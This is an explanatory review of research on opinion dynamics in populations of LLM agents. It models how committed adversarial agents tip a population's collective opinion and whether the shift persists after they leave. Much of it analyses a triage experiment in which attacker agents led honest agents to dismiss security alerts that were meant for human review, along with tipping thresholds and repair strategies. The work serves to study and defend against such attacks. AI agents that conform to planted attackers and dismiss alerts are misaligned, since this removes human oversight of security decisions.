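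In the maths discussions, friendly neighbours with the correct answer had a stronger influence than those with the wrong one. For GPT-4o mini, the couplings were 2.29 and 1.98 respectively. In the fitted formula, this is the same as giving both kinds of neighbour the average coupling of about 2.14 and biasing every agent that has friendly neighbours towards the correct answer. Such a bias would help a community recover if an adversary had pushed it towards a wrong answer. Political statements have no correct answer, so they lack this protection, and three of the four models drifted to the political right as the discussion went on.

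### Which rule fits best?

When LLM agents choose between two options after seeing how many others hold each, majority-following with a soft threshold describes their choices better than proportional copying. The evidence comes from several models, two ways of presenting the others' opinions, and prompts with and without the agent's own last answer. The main exception is when agents average opinions on a numerical scale. In that case, as in the voter model, nothing pulls the collective opinion back. The tanh formula is a convenient way to describe the S-shaped response, but these experiments don't show that it fits better than other S-shaped curves.

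A model's β and h vary between experiments, as Llama 3.1 shows. In El and colleagues' communities, its 8B version responded more strongly to friendly neighbours than any other model except GPT-4o mini. In the discussions Probine and colleagues analysed, Llama 3.1 gave its neighbours a weight of only 0.004 to 0.036. On De Nobili's grids, a preference for one word overwhelmed the influence of four neighbours.

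These results are compatible because a language model computes the probability of each answer from the whole prompt and has no separate setting for conformity. The question affects how strongly an agent leans towards one answer before it considers other agents' opinions, and the presentation of those opinions affects how much they can change that leaning. De Nobili's prompt has no topic, so the bias measured there is a preference for the word "yes" and doesn't show how biased Llama would be on a political question.

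Predicting whether a particular population will recover therefore requires measuring the response curve with the same prompt, question and number of visible agents that the population will have. The measurements also have to cover the opinion at which an attacker would leave the population. Near the B state in the earlier example, with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, an agent answers A 3.5% of the time. Four hundred answers would estimate that probability with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or about a quarter of its value.

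## What happened when stubborn agents were withdrawn from a population without memory?

When De Marzo and colleagues withdrew committed agents from populations of fifty, the manipulated opinion remained on a question about gender and disappeared on one about energy. The agents' conformity strength and bias explain the difference, because they allow two stable states on the first question and only one on the second. The theory also implies that pushing a population back toward its bias is easier than pushing it away was, even if the population doesn't recover on its own.

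### The removal experiment

Each agent in this experiment saw only a shuffled list of the others' opinions, without its own, and answered with little or no reasoning. The prompt contained no arguments, no description of the topic and no reward for agreeing, and agents gave no reasons for their answers. Because the names in the list changed at every update, an agent could not tell that some of the others never changed their opinions.

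The 35 agents committed to "biological sex classification" (B) joined fifty Gemma 3 27B agents, making up 41% of the combined population. On the energy question, the 225 committed agents made up 82%, but this much larger attack had no lasting effect. Committed agents determine how far opinion moves while they are present, but whether it stays there after they leave depends on the ordinary agents' response curve.

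Without memory, a population that starts with 95% of its agents at B is in the same state as one that an adversary pushed there before withdrawing. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore test persistence on many questions without staging an attack on each, and they did so in two ways.

Populations discussing the gender question started from seven different collective opinions, with 25 runs each. From an even split, the agents always settled on gender self-identification. When 70% of agents started with the opposing opinion, B (m = −0.4), some runs ended at self-identification and others at B. When 90% started with B (m = −0.8), virtually all runs ended there. The unstable point between the two states therefore seems to lie at around 70% to 80% B, and an adversary who leaves before the population reaches it will usually fail to cause a lasting shift. Llama 3.1 8B agents returned to gender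 self-identification from every starting point, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the question.

The broader test ran all nine models on twenty randomly chosen opinion pairs each, ten times per pair, for a total of 1,800 runs. Every run started at |m| = 0.9, with nearly all agents on the side that their bias opposes. The spinodal calculated from each pair's β and h separated the populations that stayed on that side from those that returned to the side their bias favors. This is the best evidence that a response curve measured in advance can predict whether a manipulated opinion will last.

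### How many questions are vulnerable?

Over 60% of the opinion pairs fall inside the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (the settings list the Flash-Lite version) and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers put together the list of pairs, and a different list could give quite different percentages. Some of the pairs overlap. For example, two set a right to die against preserving life at all costs, and several concern guns, abortion or healthcare.

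The boundary is also calculated for an infinitely large population. Among fifty agents, random fluctuations can soon end a B state that lies just inside the boundary.

Larger populations should hold a B state longer, provided conformity doesn't weaken as they grow. Conformity didn't weaken in the three newer models mentioned earlier, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that it fell with group size in most of the older models they studied. Once β dropped below one, a manipulated opinion would fade.

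### The tipping threshold

To calculate how many committed agents can tip a population, we extend the earlier formula for the visible opinion to committed agents on either side. With z of them per ordinary agent, all stating the same opinion s (+1 for A, −1 for B), it becomes

m_tot = (m + zs) / (1 + z)

The ordinary agents respond to m_tot instead of m, so they settle where m = tanh[β(m_tot + h)]. Rearranging the definition gives m = m_tot + z(m_tot − s), and equating the two expressions for m gives the equation that De Marzo and colleagues use:

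m_tot = tanh[β(m_tot + h)] + z(s − m_tot)

As with the spinodal, a stable state disappears when it merges with the unstable one. At that point, both sides of the equation have the same slope with respect to m_tot:

1 = β(1 − m²) − z, which gives |m| = √(1 − (1 + z)/β)

Substituting this m into the equation and solving for z gives the tipping threshold, z_c. It has no simple formula, but it is easy to find numerically.

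It helps to write the steady state in terms of m alone:

m = tanh{[β/(1 + z)] × [m + h(1 + z) + zs]}

This is the Curie-Weiss equation again, with a conformity strength of β/(1 + z) and a bias of h(1 + z) + zs. Committed agents therefore add a bias towards their own opinion. They also make the ordinary agents less responsive to one another, because each ordinary agent is a smaller part of what the others see.

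When β = 2 and h = 0.1, the threshold for an adversary promoting B in a population at A is z = 0.284. At that point, the effective conformity strength is 1.56 and the effective bias is −0.155, the largest bias that the A state can withstand at that strength. For fifty ordinary agents, this means 14.2 committed agents, so the adversary needs 15. If the population is at B and a defender promotes A, the threshold is z = 0.109, or 5.5 committed agents, so the defender needs six.

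The table gives the numbers for fifty ordinary agents with different values of β and h.

| Conformity strength β | Bias towards A | Committed agents needed to tip A to B | Committed agents needed to tip B back to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 27 | none, since B doesn't last |
| 3 | 0.1 | 22 | 12 |

A stronger bias makes the attack harder and the repair easier. Stronger conformity makes both harder, so a population that resists the attack may also be hard to repair.

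De Marzo and colleagues' equation suggests that thresholds below 10% adversarial agents occur near the edge of the metastable region, although they write that these occur for some pairs deep inside it. For an attack against the bias, the threshold is below 10% of all agents only if β is below about 1.6, and the manipulated state is then fragile too. Low thresholds also occur when the adversary promotes the option that the agents already lean towards. In a small population, chance can lower the threshold further by carrying opinion past the unstable point early.

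De Marzo and colleagues point out that the formula depends on the share of visible opinion that comes from committed agents. If agents read posts instead of a list with one entry per agent, five committed agents that post three times as often as everyone else count as fifteen. A limit on the number of accounts would not address this extra influence.

### The sweep and its loop

To measure hysteresis, the researchers started with thirty agents committed to B (z = −0.6, with the sign showing the side) and reduced this number to zero. They then added agents committed to A until there were thirty (z = +0.6), and reversed the process. Each stage began with the opinions left by the one before. On the gender question, three such cycles with Gemma 3 27B all traced a loop. With no committed agents present, the population was at B when z was rising and at A when z was falling.

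For comparison, a large population with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1 would stay at B until z rose to +0.11, and at A until z fell to −0.28. Between these values, it can be in either state. A manipulated opinion persists after the adversary leaves only because this range includes z = 0.

A population can show hysteresis and still recover completely. With a bias of 0.3, two states exist only while z is between about −0.54 and −0.12. An adversary could tip 50 such agents to B with 27 committed ones, then withdraw 20 of them and hold the population at B with the remaining 7. When those 7 leave as well, the population returns to A.

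De Marzo and colleagues defined the tipping point as the value of z at which m crosses zero. Across models and opinion pairs, the measured tipping points scattered around the predicted ones, and their averages followed the predictions closely in both directions. The evidence that a population has two stable states is that the upward and downward crossings occur at different values of z. A crossing alone doesn't prove this, because m also crosses zero in a monostable population when the committed agents change sides.

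### Did the sweep move too fast?

That difference could also arise if the sweep was too fast for opinions to keep up. The researchers allowed 100 steps at the first value of z and 50 at each later one, then averaged m over another 25. Their methods section defines a step as the update of one agent. If that is taken literally, each later value of z lasted only one and a half rounds, and about 18 of the fifty agents had not yet updated at that value when the measurement began.

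At that speed, a population with only one state would trace a loop. With β = 0.8, no bias and committed agents changed five at a time, m at z = 0 would be about −0.26 on the way up and +0.26 on the way down. In a slow sweep, m would be zero both times.

The steps may instead be full rounds, in which every agent updates once on average. In the 2024 coordination study, De Marzo and colleagues also defined a time step as one agent's update, but their "t = 10" meant ten updates per agent. The new paper's hysteresis experiment may count steps the same way. Each value of z would then have lasted 75 rounds, long enough for lag to be negligible except very close to a tipping point.

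The measured thresholds support this second reading. In a sweep with one and a half rounds per value, the population with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1 would cross zero at about z = −0.52, far beyond the predicted −0.28, because it would still be moving towards B while the adversary added more agents. Measured thresholds would then be consistently too high, but they average close to the predictions. Changing z by one agent at a time would reduce the discrepancy, and the researchers don't give the size of their increments. Checking the published code or repeating the sweep at half the speed would settle the question.

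Even if lag widened the loop, it could not explain the populations that started at |m| = 0.9, since nothing was changing around them.

### Is the change irreversible?

According to the paper's abstract, a small number of adversarial agents can "irreversibly" shift a population. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, also describes the populations as permanently flipped. De Marzo was more cautious in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, saying that reversing the conditions that caused the shift "does not simply undo it".

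In the sweep, agents committed to A brought a population back from B, so an outside push can reverse the change. It is harder to say whether the change would ever reverse without one, because De Marzo and colleagues don't state in their text how long they followed the populations after removing the committed agents, or how long the runs from |m| = 0.9 lasted. If each lasted ten rounds, as in the 2024 study, a state with an average lifetime of only 100 rounds would have survived 90% of the time.

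The prompt could make B permanent for a reason unrelated to conformity. It presents the two options only as the opinions of other agents, so once all fifty agents hold B, no prompt mentions A. An agent could then return to A only by producing its exact wording without seeing it in the prompt, because the software discards any reply that matches neither option and leaves the agent's opinion unchanged.

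Unanimity would then be permanent, as in the voter model, where agents can't choose an opinion that nobody holds. The populations may thus follow the Ising model until the last dissenter disappears and the voter model afterwards. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, an agent in the B state answers A 3.5% of the time, so all fifty agents would answer B in about 17% of rounds if the response curve held right up to unanimity. The population would probably become unanimous within a few dozen rounds and then stay that way, whereas in the Ising model the B state lasts about 20,000 rounds on average.

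The prompt doesn't explain why opinion moves towards B. Populations that start at |m| = 0.9 still contain two or three agents with the other opinion, so the list includes both options, and most of the dissenters still join the majority. But to find out how long the B state really lasts, an experimenter would have to name both options in every prompt. The return to renewable energy suggests that unanimity may not always trap a population. Either some agents still held that opinion when the 225 left, or Gemma supplied the missing option itself.

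Discarding invalid replies could also make opinions look more stable than they are. If a model often refuses to take sides, its agents would often keep the opinions they already had. Since agents don't see their own opinions, the refusals wouldn't change the steady states, but they would slow any return to A.

### Pushing the population back

Finding and removing every adversarial agent after an attack only brings z back to zero. In the example with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, the population then stays at B. To return it to A, the defender has to push z past zero by adding at least six agents committed to A.

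As with a temporary field, the added agents can leave once m has passed the unstable point at −0.203. Six agents are barely enough to push m past that point, so in a large population with the same ratio, it takes about 18 rounds. With the equivalent of ten agents per fifty, it takes about four.

Fifteen adversaries take about 20 rounds to move the same population from A to below −0.203, while 35 take a little over two. An attack with many agents can therefore finish before anyone notices it, and removing the adversaries then is too late.

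A defender who controls what agents see could move the population to A without using committed agents. If every agent received an evenly split list for one round, about 60% would answer A. This would bring m to about +0.2, well above the unstable point, and the population would move to A on its own. This would work because the agents have no memory, so the manipulated opinion exists only in the lists they read.

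Nobody has yet tested these repairs as a response to an attack. They also assume that the defender knows which opinion the population should hold. The agents cannot tell six defenders promoting A from six adversaries doing the same, and the easiest attack is to promote the option that a population already leans towards.

### Has anyone else found the same thing?

The closest independent test is in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026). The researchers gave thirty agents claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, such as a plausible 22°C or an implausible 45°C. They raised the share of committed agents, which always believed the claim, from zero to 40% and then lowered it back to zero. With both Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, the population still fully accepted the claim when no committed agents remained. The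 difference between the rising and falling paths was largest for the implausible claim, because it needed the largest share of committed agents to become established and then persisted as well as the others.

This confirms that an opinion can remain after its promoters are gone, but the agents differed from those of De Marzo and colleagues in ways that make persistence more likely. The prompt told each believer that it believed the claim and asked whether it would maintain or abandon that belief. It also told agents that they tend to accept a claim when enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. This builds in some of the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues left to the model.

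Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. Their experiment doesn't measure that, because they withdrew the agents committed to the claim but never added agents that permanently rejected it. Reversing the consensus could take more or fewer committed agents than creating it did. The runs also lasted only 20 steps. Even if all 15 runs for a claim spent 20 steps without committed agents and kept the consensus, the result would rule out only average consensus lifetimes below about 100 steps, at 95% confidence.

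He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, found that the effect remaining after an attack depended on how long the attack lasted. They simulated an online discussion about abortion among 200 agents with profiles based on Reddit users. Most of these agents started in favour of abortion, and the researchers added 80 agents that argued against it. When the 80 left after 10 of the 50 rounds, the share against abortion ended only one percentage point higher than in a discussion without them. When they left after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher.

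The researchers interpret this as a threshold beyond which the new beliefs sustain themselves. But the populations that were attacked for longer also had less time to recover, 20 rounds instead of 40, so a slow return to the original opinion could produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require following every population for the same number of rounds after the attackers leave. The shift was also small, so it doesn't show a population moving from one majority to the other, as Gemma's population did.

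Other populations have resisted capture or recovered from it. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, the committed agents did not persuade the others, but they made up only a tenth of all agents. That corresponds to z = 0.11, well below the 0.28 needed in the worked example, so their failure is not evidence against a tipping threshold. Magistrali and Shani's result is a more direct challenge, because their committed agents did shift the population, and average opinion moved back after they left.

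## Why did a population with short memories recover from its attackers?

The agents followed one another too weakly to sustain the opinion their attackers had spread. Magistrali and Shani replaced half of a population of twelve with attackers that dismissed every security alert. The six remaining agents then met dismissals in about 86% of their encounters but dismissed the alert only 69% of the time. When agents dismiss alerts less often than they see others do so, the majority for dismissal shrinks once the attackers stop contributing to it. This population soon returned to about its earlier level.

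### The triage task

Every agent in the study runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The agents all read the same alert, about a data transfer that followed a change in permissions, and choose whether to keep it open for human review or dismiss it. Each round has twelve meetings between randomly chosen pairs. The two agents in a pair choose without seeing each other's choice, and each then stores both choices in a memory that holds its last five meetings. An agent averages two meetings per round, so its memory is completely replaced in about two and a half rounds.

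The prompt states that an agent gains 100 points for matching its partner's choice and loses 50 for differing. It also instructs agents to keep the alert open if material uncertainty remains, and to make their own judgement. The scoring can conflict with these instructions when an agent thinks the alert deserves review but expects its partner to dismiss it.

After 15 rounds without interference, the researchers replace some agents with attackers committed to dismissal. In the main tests, the attackers also give a fixed justification in the voice of a senior analyst, while the honest agents' reasons stay hidden.

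Whether to dismiss the main alert is a close decision. An agent on its own dismisses it about a third of the time, and agents in an unattacked population dismiss it a little over half the time. Agents in an unattacked population dismiss a second alert only about a quarter of the time, and the main difference is that one minor log record is still missing from it.

### How five memories become a forecast

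Let d be the number of dismissals among the five partner choices an agent remembers, and let g(d) be the average probability that the agent dismisses the alert. Magistrali and Shani measured g(d) in the rounds before any attack, when agents' memories naturally varied from zero to five dismissals. For the second alert, g(d) was 0.21, 0.22, 0.27, 0.35, 0.49 and 0.66 for d = 0 to 5, so agents that remembered only dismissals still kept the alert open about a third of the time.

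To get from one agent to the population, suppose that honest agents dismiss the alert at a rate p, between 0 and 1. (With dismissal as opinion A, the collective opinion is m = 2p − 1, and response slopes are the same on both scales.) If k of the twelve agents are attackers, each choice that an honest agent remembers is a dismissal with probability

s = [k + (11 − k)p] / 11

The researchers treat the five remembered choices as independent. The number of dismissals then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in five tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability s. Averaging g(d) over this distribution gives the rate at which honest agents will dismiss next:

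F(p) = Σ (5 choose d) s^d (1 − s)^(5−d) g(d)

The forecast is the fixed point of F, the rate p at which F(p) = p. This condition is the counterpart of the Curie-Weiss equation, with a measured curve in place of tanh.

For the second alert, the fixed point is 0.245 without attackers and 0.478 with six. If the attackers leave when honest agents are dismissing at a rate of 0.60, applying F repeatedly with k = 0 gives rates of 0.38, then 0.28, then 0.25. Each step represents roughly one turnover of the agents' memories, so most of the attack's effect should be gone within a few rounds.

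The next table compares the forecasts for the main alert with the results. Magistrali and Shani fixed each forecast before running the attack. The last column gives s, calculated from the measured rates.

| Attackers among twelve agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate | Share of dismissals among the choices they met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.537 | 0.528 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.68 |
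| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.717 | 0.688 | 0.86 |

A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.05 of the result. This was an easy test for two, four and five attackers, because a constant guess of 0.65 would have passed all three times. But that guess would have been off by 0.029 on average, while the forecasts were off by only 0.006, so the undisturbed rounds contained useful information about the attacks.

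The data contained less information about the exact shape of the curve. Across ten other combinations of attack strength and population size, a straight line fitted to the same data had an average error of 0.010, compared with 0.022 for the measured curve g(d). The table also suggests a nearly straight line. When the share of dismissals that agents meet rises by ten percentage points, their own dismissal rate rises by about five. Near its resting point, this population therefore behaves much like a voter model in which agents ignore the others half the time, which has only one steady state.

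Forecasting was less accurate when the researchers gave a single agent made-up histories instead of using records from a population. The forecast for the unattacked population was then 0.18 too high.

### Recovery after five or thirty rounds

In the clearest recovery test, six attackers stayed for five or thirty rounds, and then honest agents with empty memories replaced them. Eight populations went through each version. In the last three rounds of the attack, the honest agents' dismissal rate averaged 0.696 in the short version and 0.658 in the long one. Thirty rounds later, it had fallen to 0.529 and 0.531, close to the rates of 0.529 and 0.543 before the attack.

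It makes sense that the longer attack had no greater effect. In five rounds, an agent has about ten meetings, enough to fill its memory twice. Another 25 rounds can't add to what it remembers, so they could matter only if the population as a whole were still moving towards a second state.

These averages could hide a small lasting effect. The researchers forecast that the average difference between "before" and "after" would usually be within 0.033 of zero if a population recovered completely. The five-round attack had raised dismissal by 0.167, so up to a fifth of that rise could have remained and still looked like complete recovery.

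In each version, five of the eight populations ended within 0.05 of their own earlier level, which is about the number expected if all eight had fully recovered. Populations of twelve agents fluctuate a lot. The forecast range implies that the difference between a fully recovered population's final and earlier levels has a standard deviation of about 0.057, so such a population would end within 0.05 of its earlier level about 62% of the time.

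The second alert is a harder test because the attack reversed the majority. The honest agents' dismissal rate rose from about 0.25 to 0.58 by the end of the five-round attack and to 0.60 by the end of the thirty-round attack. After the attackers left, it fell to 0.253 and 0.229, respectively. The researchers classified the thirty-round result as inconclusive because 0.229 is just below the forecast range, which began at 0.231. But this means the agents recovered more than forecast, and all eight populations in the thirty-round version ended within 0.05 of their earlier level.

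The model failed differently here, forecasting a dismissal rate of only 0.48 at the end of the thirty-round attack. With the same number of dismissals in memory, agents dismissed the alert more often than they had before the attack. This may be because a simple count leaves out who dismissed the alert and what reason they gave. The extra influence, whatever its source, disappeared once the attackers were gone.

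### Replacing, neutralising or removing the attackers

Magistrali and Shani also compared three remedies, this time waiting until a population was "captured". They counted a population as captured after three rounds in a row in which at least five of the six honest agents (the threshold was 75%) had most recently chosen dismissal. They then replaced the attackers with new agents, neutralised them by making them honest but giving them memories from the captured population, or removed them and left the six honest agents on their own. They ran each remedy four times.

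| Remedy | Final dismissal rate | Runs that ended within 0.05 of their own earlier level | Rounds of follow-up | Runs that re-entered capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.522 | 4 of 4 | 55 | 0 of 4 |
| Neutralise | 0.546 | 3 of 4 | 60 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove | 0.535 | 1 of 4 | 90 | 4 of 4 |

All three averages fell within their forecast ranges. The neutralised populations are the most informative about memory because all twelve agents began the recovery with memories from the captured state, yet those memories weren't enough to keep dismissal high.

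Removal may look like the worst remedy only because it left six agents, and smaller populations fluctuate more. Judging by the widths of the forecast ranges, even a fully recovered population of six would end within 0.05 of its earlier level only about half the time, so four runs would produce one success or none about a quarter of the time.

The re-entries don't establish a second state either. Unattacked populations also met the definition of capture, in one of eight runs in one set and three of eight in another. All four removal runs that re-entered capture did so between rounds 48 and 56, when follow-up of the other two groups was ending or about to end. None of the four was still captured when observation stopped. But four independent chance events would fall this close together only about 1% of the time, so the runs may have shared something besides their small size.

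Every run left the captured state within nine rounds of the remedy, but would probably have done so soon even if the attackers had stayed. Capture required honest agents to dismiss the alert at a rate of five in six, or 83%, and even with six attackers present they averaged only about 69%, so populations were captured only when dismissal happened to be unusually high. The return of the average dismissal rate to about 53% is better evidence of recovery.

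The researchers repeated the replacement test with eight new runs, but the result was inconclusive. All eight populations became captured, and their average dismissal rate ended within its forecast range. The researchers had also required the average to stay within 0.05 of its earlier level for five rounds in a row, but it never did, and only four of the eight runs ended close to their own earlier level. The forecast range was also wide. If the model is right, the average of four runs would fall outside such a range at most 0.1% of the time, so landing inside it can't confirm recovery very precisely. It does rule out the populations having stayed at the attacked level of about 0.69.

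### Could these agents sustain a second state?

Magistrali and Shani also argue from the response curve that no second state exists. The slope of F is

F′(p) = 5 × (11 − k)/11 × (a weighted average of the five steps in g)

where a step is the increase in g(d) when an agent remembers one more dismissal. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the slope is never more than five times the largest step. For the main alert, that step is 0.181, which gives a bound of 0.904. Since this is below one, the fitted model has only one steady state.

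The bound depends heavily on a small amount of data. When the researchers resampled their twelve calibration runs 2,000 times, 95% of the resulting bounds lay between 0.783 and 1.021, and about 5% were above 1. The largest step always involved agents that remembered five dismissals, and such agents made only 185 decisions.

The argument also depends on the sampling temperature. All populations ran at 0.7, and lower temperatures make the steps steeper. Recalculating the probabilities gives a bound of 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5, 1.12 at 0.35 and 1.19 at 0.2. The argument therefore no longer excludes a second state at these temperatures, but the researchers ran no populations at them, so whether one exists is untested.

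A second state can exist only if the slope exceeds one somewhere and the curve crosses the line F(p) = p three times. A bound above one on the slope doesn't guarantee either condition. The slope reaches the bound only if every memory in the population sits at the steepest step, and real memories are spread over several values of d. Over the range of dismissal rates that the fitted population can sustain, the highest slope was 0.612 (interval 0.567 to 0.670).

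For example, sharpening the second alert's six average probabilities from a temperature of 0.7 to 0.2 would change them to 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.10, 0.47 and 0.91. The largest step would then be 0.45, so the bound would be 2.2. But each step would be larger than the one before, so F would bend upwards all the way. It would start above the line F = p, at 0.01 when p = 0, and end below it, at 0.91 when p = 1. Such a curve crosses the line exactly once, so the population would still have a single steady state, close to zero dismissals.

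For the main alert at a temperature of 0.7, the attacks provide evidence that doesn't depend on the bound. A population without attackers can sustain a dismissal rate only if agents who meet that rate also produce it. At every attack strength in the earlier table, honest agents dismissed the alert less often than the agents they met. Agents who met 86% dismissals produced 69%. For the two rates to match anywhere above that point, the response curve would need an average slope of at least 2.2 from there, more than twice the upper end of the interval for the bound. The attackers' arguments probably also made agents dismiss more often than the same number of dismissals from honest partners would have.

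The researchers also checked that their method doesn't predict recovery automatically. They built an artificial population with two stable states and a slope bound of 2.67. When the undisturbed data covered the steep part of the population's response curve, the method correctly forecast that the manipulated state would persist. When the data missed the steep part, the forecast curve was flat, and the predicted capture was too small for a recovery test to go ahead. Undisturbed data from a population that rarely strays from its usual opinion may therefore reveal little about whether it has another stable state.

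### Why did one population stay and the other recover?

The Gemma 3 27B population that De Marzo and colleagues attacked kept its new opinion on the gender question after the committed agents left. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Population that stayed | Population that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Ordinary agents before the attack | 50 | 12 |
| What an agent sees | Current opinions of all others | Its last five meetings |
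| Reward for matching | None | +100 or −50 points |
| Question | Two political positions, without context | A described alert, with guidance on how to judge it |
| Sampling temperature | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The results are consistent, because De Marzo and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B populations also recovered on the same gender question where Gemma populations got stuck. Across the hundred opinion pairs, smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B generally had lower conformity strength and fewer pairs with two stable states. A Llama population might still get stuck on a question that does have two stable states.

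An independent experiment also found little conformity in this model. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026) told each agent that it preferred one of two fruits for decorating a room, and that the colleagues it had consulted preferred the other. The researchers varied the social pressure, for example by making the vote public or part of a performance review, or by saying that the colleagues had seen the room. Of six models, only Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes. The larger Llama 3.1 70B sided with the colleagues every time when the vote was public.

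However, low conformity isn't a fixed property of Llama 3.1 8B. El and colleagues found that agents running on it strongly influenced each other, and in the triage task the number of remembered dismissals clearly changed its answers. The population recovered because the answers changed too gradually with that number to support a second stable state.

Short memories and rewards for matching don't cause recovery on their own. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used almost the same game, with random pairs, five remembered meetings, and the same points for matching and differing. But its agents ran on three 70-billion-parameter Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they chose between meaningless letters. Once a population had agreed on a letter, it normally kept it. Llama 3.1 70B agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the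 time after one successful match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch, so agents in a unanimous population would rarely choose a different letter.

Ashery and colleagues also started populations with the same letter in every agent's memory, as a completely successful attack would leave them. When that letter was the weaker of two, Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned it on their own. The other models' populations abandoned it only after the researchers added committed agents. Whether a population recovers can therefore depend on the model, even in the same game.

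If anything, the reward for matching should have helped the attackers. An agent that cared only about points would choose whatever most of its remembered partners had chosen. With two options and five memories, this rule has a response slope of 1.9 at an even split, and both unanimous states would be stable. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that a similar rule described Gemini 2.0 Flash agents well in a game with the same points and ten letters. In the triage task, the slope at the population's resting point was only 0.47. The agents may have matched less because the alert, unlike the letters, had content, and the prompt told them to judge it for themselves. It's also possible that the 8B model is less consistent at working out which choice would earn points.

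The main alert being a close call doesn't explain the recovery either. In the Ising model, a population that conforms strongly enough can sustain either opinion more easily when the bias is weak. Such a population would have moved away from an even split before any attack, but these populations stayed near 53% dismissals. Magistrali and Shani tested the opposite extreme with a rule that forbade dismissal when an audit record was missing. Under that rule, honest agents dismissed the alert about 1% of the time, both without attackers and with six attackers that gave no reasons, so the attack created no new opinion that could persist.

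Population size is a more serious concern, because a population of twelve can leave a metastable state by chance within a few dozen rounds. All of the recovery tests used twelve agents or fewer, so they can't directly show what a larger population would do. But agents in this task respond to five remembered meetings whatever the population size, and the forecast equation hardly changes with size. When half of the agents were attackers, the honest ones dismissed the alert 69% of the time in populations of 12, 68% in populations of 24 and 67% in populations of 48. In unattacked populations, the average stayed at about 53%, and its variance fell in proportion to 1/N, as expected around a single steady state. The older models that De Marzo and colleagues tested in 2024 showed that small groups don't necessarily conform less.

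The difference in sampling temperature is harder to dismiss, because the slope bound for the triage agents rises above one at a temperature of 0.2, which De Marzo and colleagues used. Their Llama populations recovered on the gender question even at that temperature, but we can't infer from this what would happen in the triage task.

How agents see one another's opinions may also matter. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, showing an agent five neighbours' numerical opinions instead of one raised its response per point of change from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5. A list of 49 current opinions could likewise affect an agent more than five remembered meetings, even if the proportions of each opinion were the same.

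The weak response of Llama 3.1 8B is the best explanation for the recovery, but nobody has separated the model's effect from the effects of the prompt and the way agents meet. The obvious test is to run a more conforming model on the triage task. Magistrali and Shani screened several other models for this, but when alone, most gave nearly the same answer to each alert every time. For example, two Qwen2.5 models almost never dismissed two of the six alerts and almost always dismissed the other four. None had an alert uncertain enough to meet the conditions for a population test. A fair comparison would need a new alert on which both models give mixed answers, the same memories, rewards and attackers, and enough agents to keep a second state from quickly ending by chance.

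## Does memory make a manipulated state last longer?

A memory of the last few encounters delays recovery by a few rounds, but doesn't by itself sustain a manipulated opinion. With another kind of memory, in which agents grow more reluctant to switch the longer they hold an opinion, a population that would otherwise recover may stay in the manipulated state. The adversary's text can also influence agents indefinitely if it remains in a file they keep reading, although in that case the manipulation hasn't really ended.

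### Four places where influence can remain

| Where the influence remains | What is left when the adversary leaves | Has the influence ended? |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' current opinions | Only what ordinary agents now say | Yes |
| A short rolling memory | The adversary's statements, until new encounters push them out | After a few rounds |
| A lasting store or shared document | The adversary's text, or notes that agents wrote because of it | Not while agents still read it |
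| The model's weights | A changed response curve | No, because the update rule itself is different |

The memoryless populations of De Marzo and colleagues are the cleanest case, because past influences survive there only in the agents' current opinions.

Even agents with short memories can retain traces of the manipulation for longer than the average time it takes to replace their memories. Agents that remember five encounters and have two per round replace their memories in two and a half rounds on average. But the pairing is random, so at that point about 44% of agents still remember at least one encounter from before the adversary left. After five rounds about 3% do, and after eight rounds probably none do in a population of 24.

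A shared document acts like a field that stays on. Suppose a large population has β = 0.8 and a bias of 0.1 towards A, so its only steady state is m = +0.33. If the adversary leaves behind a document that adds a field of −0.3 for every agent, the population settles at m = −0.52 and stays there until someone deletes the document. It then returns to +0.33, so the shift was not hysteresis, although it looked like it while the document remained. To demonstrate hysteresis, an experimenter therefore has to restore everything agents read, apart from one another's opinions, to what it was before the attack.

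### Why the collective opinion is no longer enough

Without memory, the collective opinion m and the update rule are enough to predict what a fully connected population will do next. With memory, two populations with the same m can go on to behave differently. Suppose each agent chooses whatever most of its last five partners chose, and two populations are both evenly split in their latest choices. In the first, every agent remembers three partners choosing A and two choosing B, so all of them will choose A next. In the second, the counts are reversed, so all of them will choose B. To predict the next choices, we need to know how many agents are in each memory state.

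An agent that knows only its own last answer doesn't add to the state in this way, since m already counts how many agents gave each answer. But this knowledge can slow recovery. If agents repeat their last answer with probability s and otherwise follow a response curve with expected opinion F(m), then

dm/dt = (1 − s)[F(m) − m]

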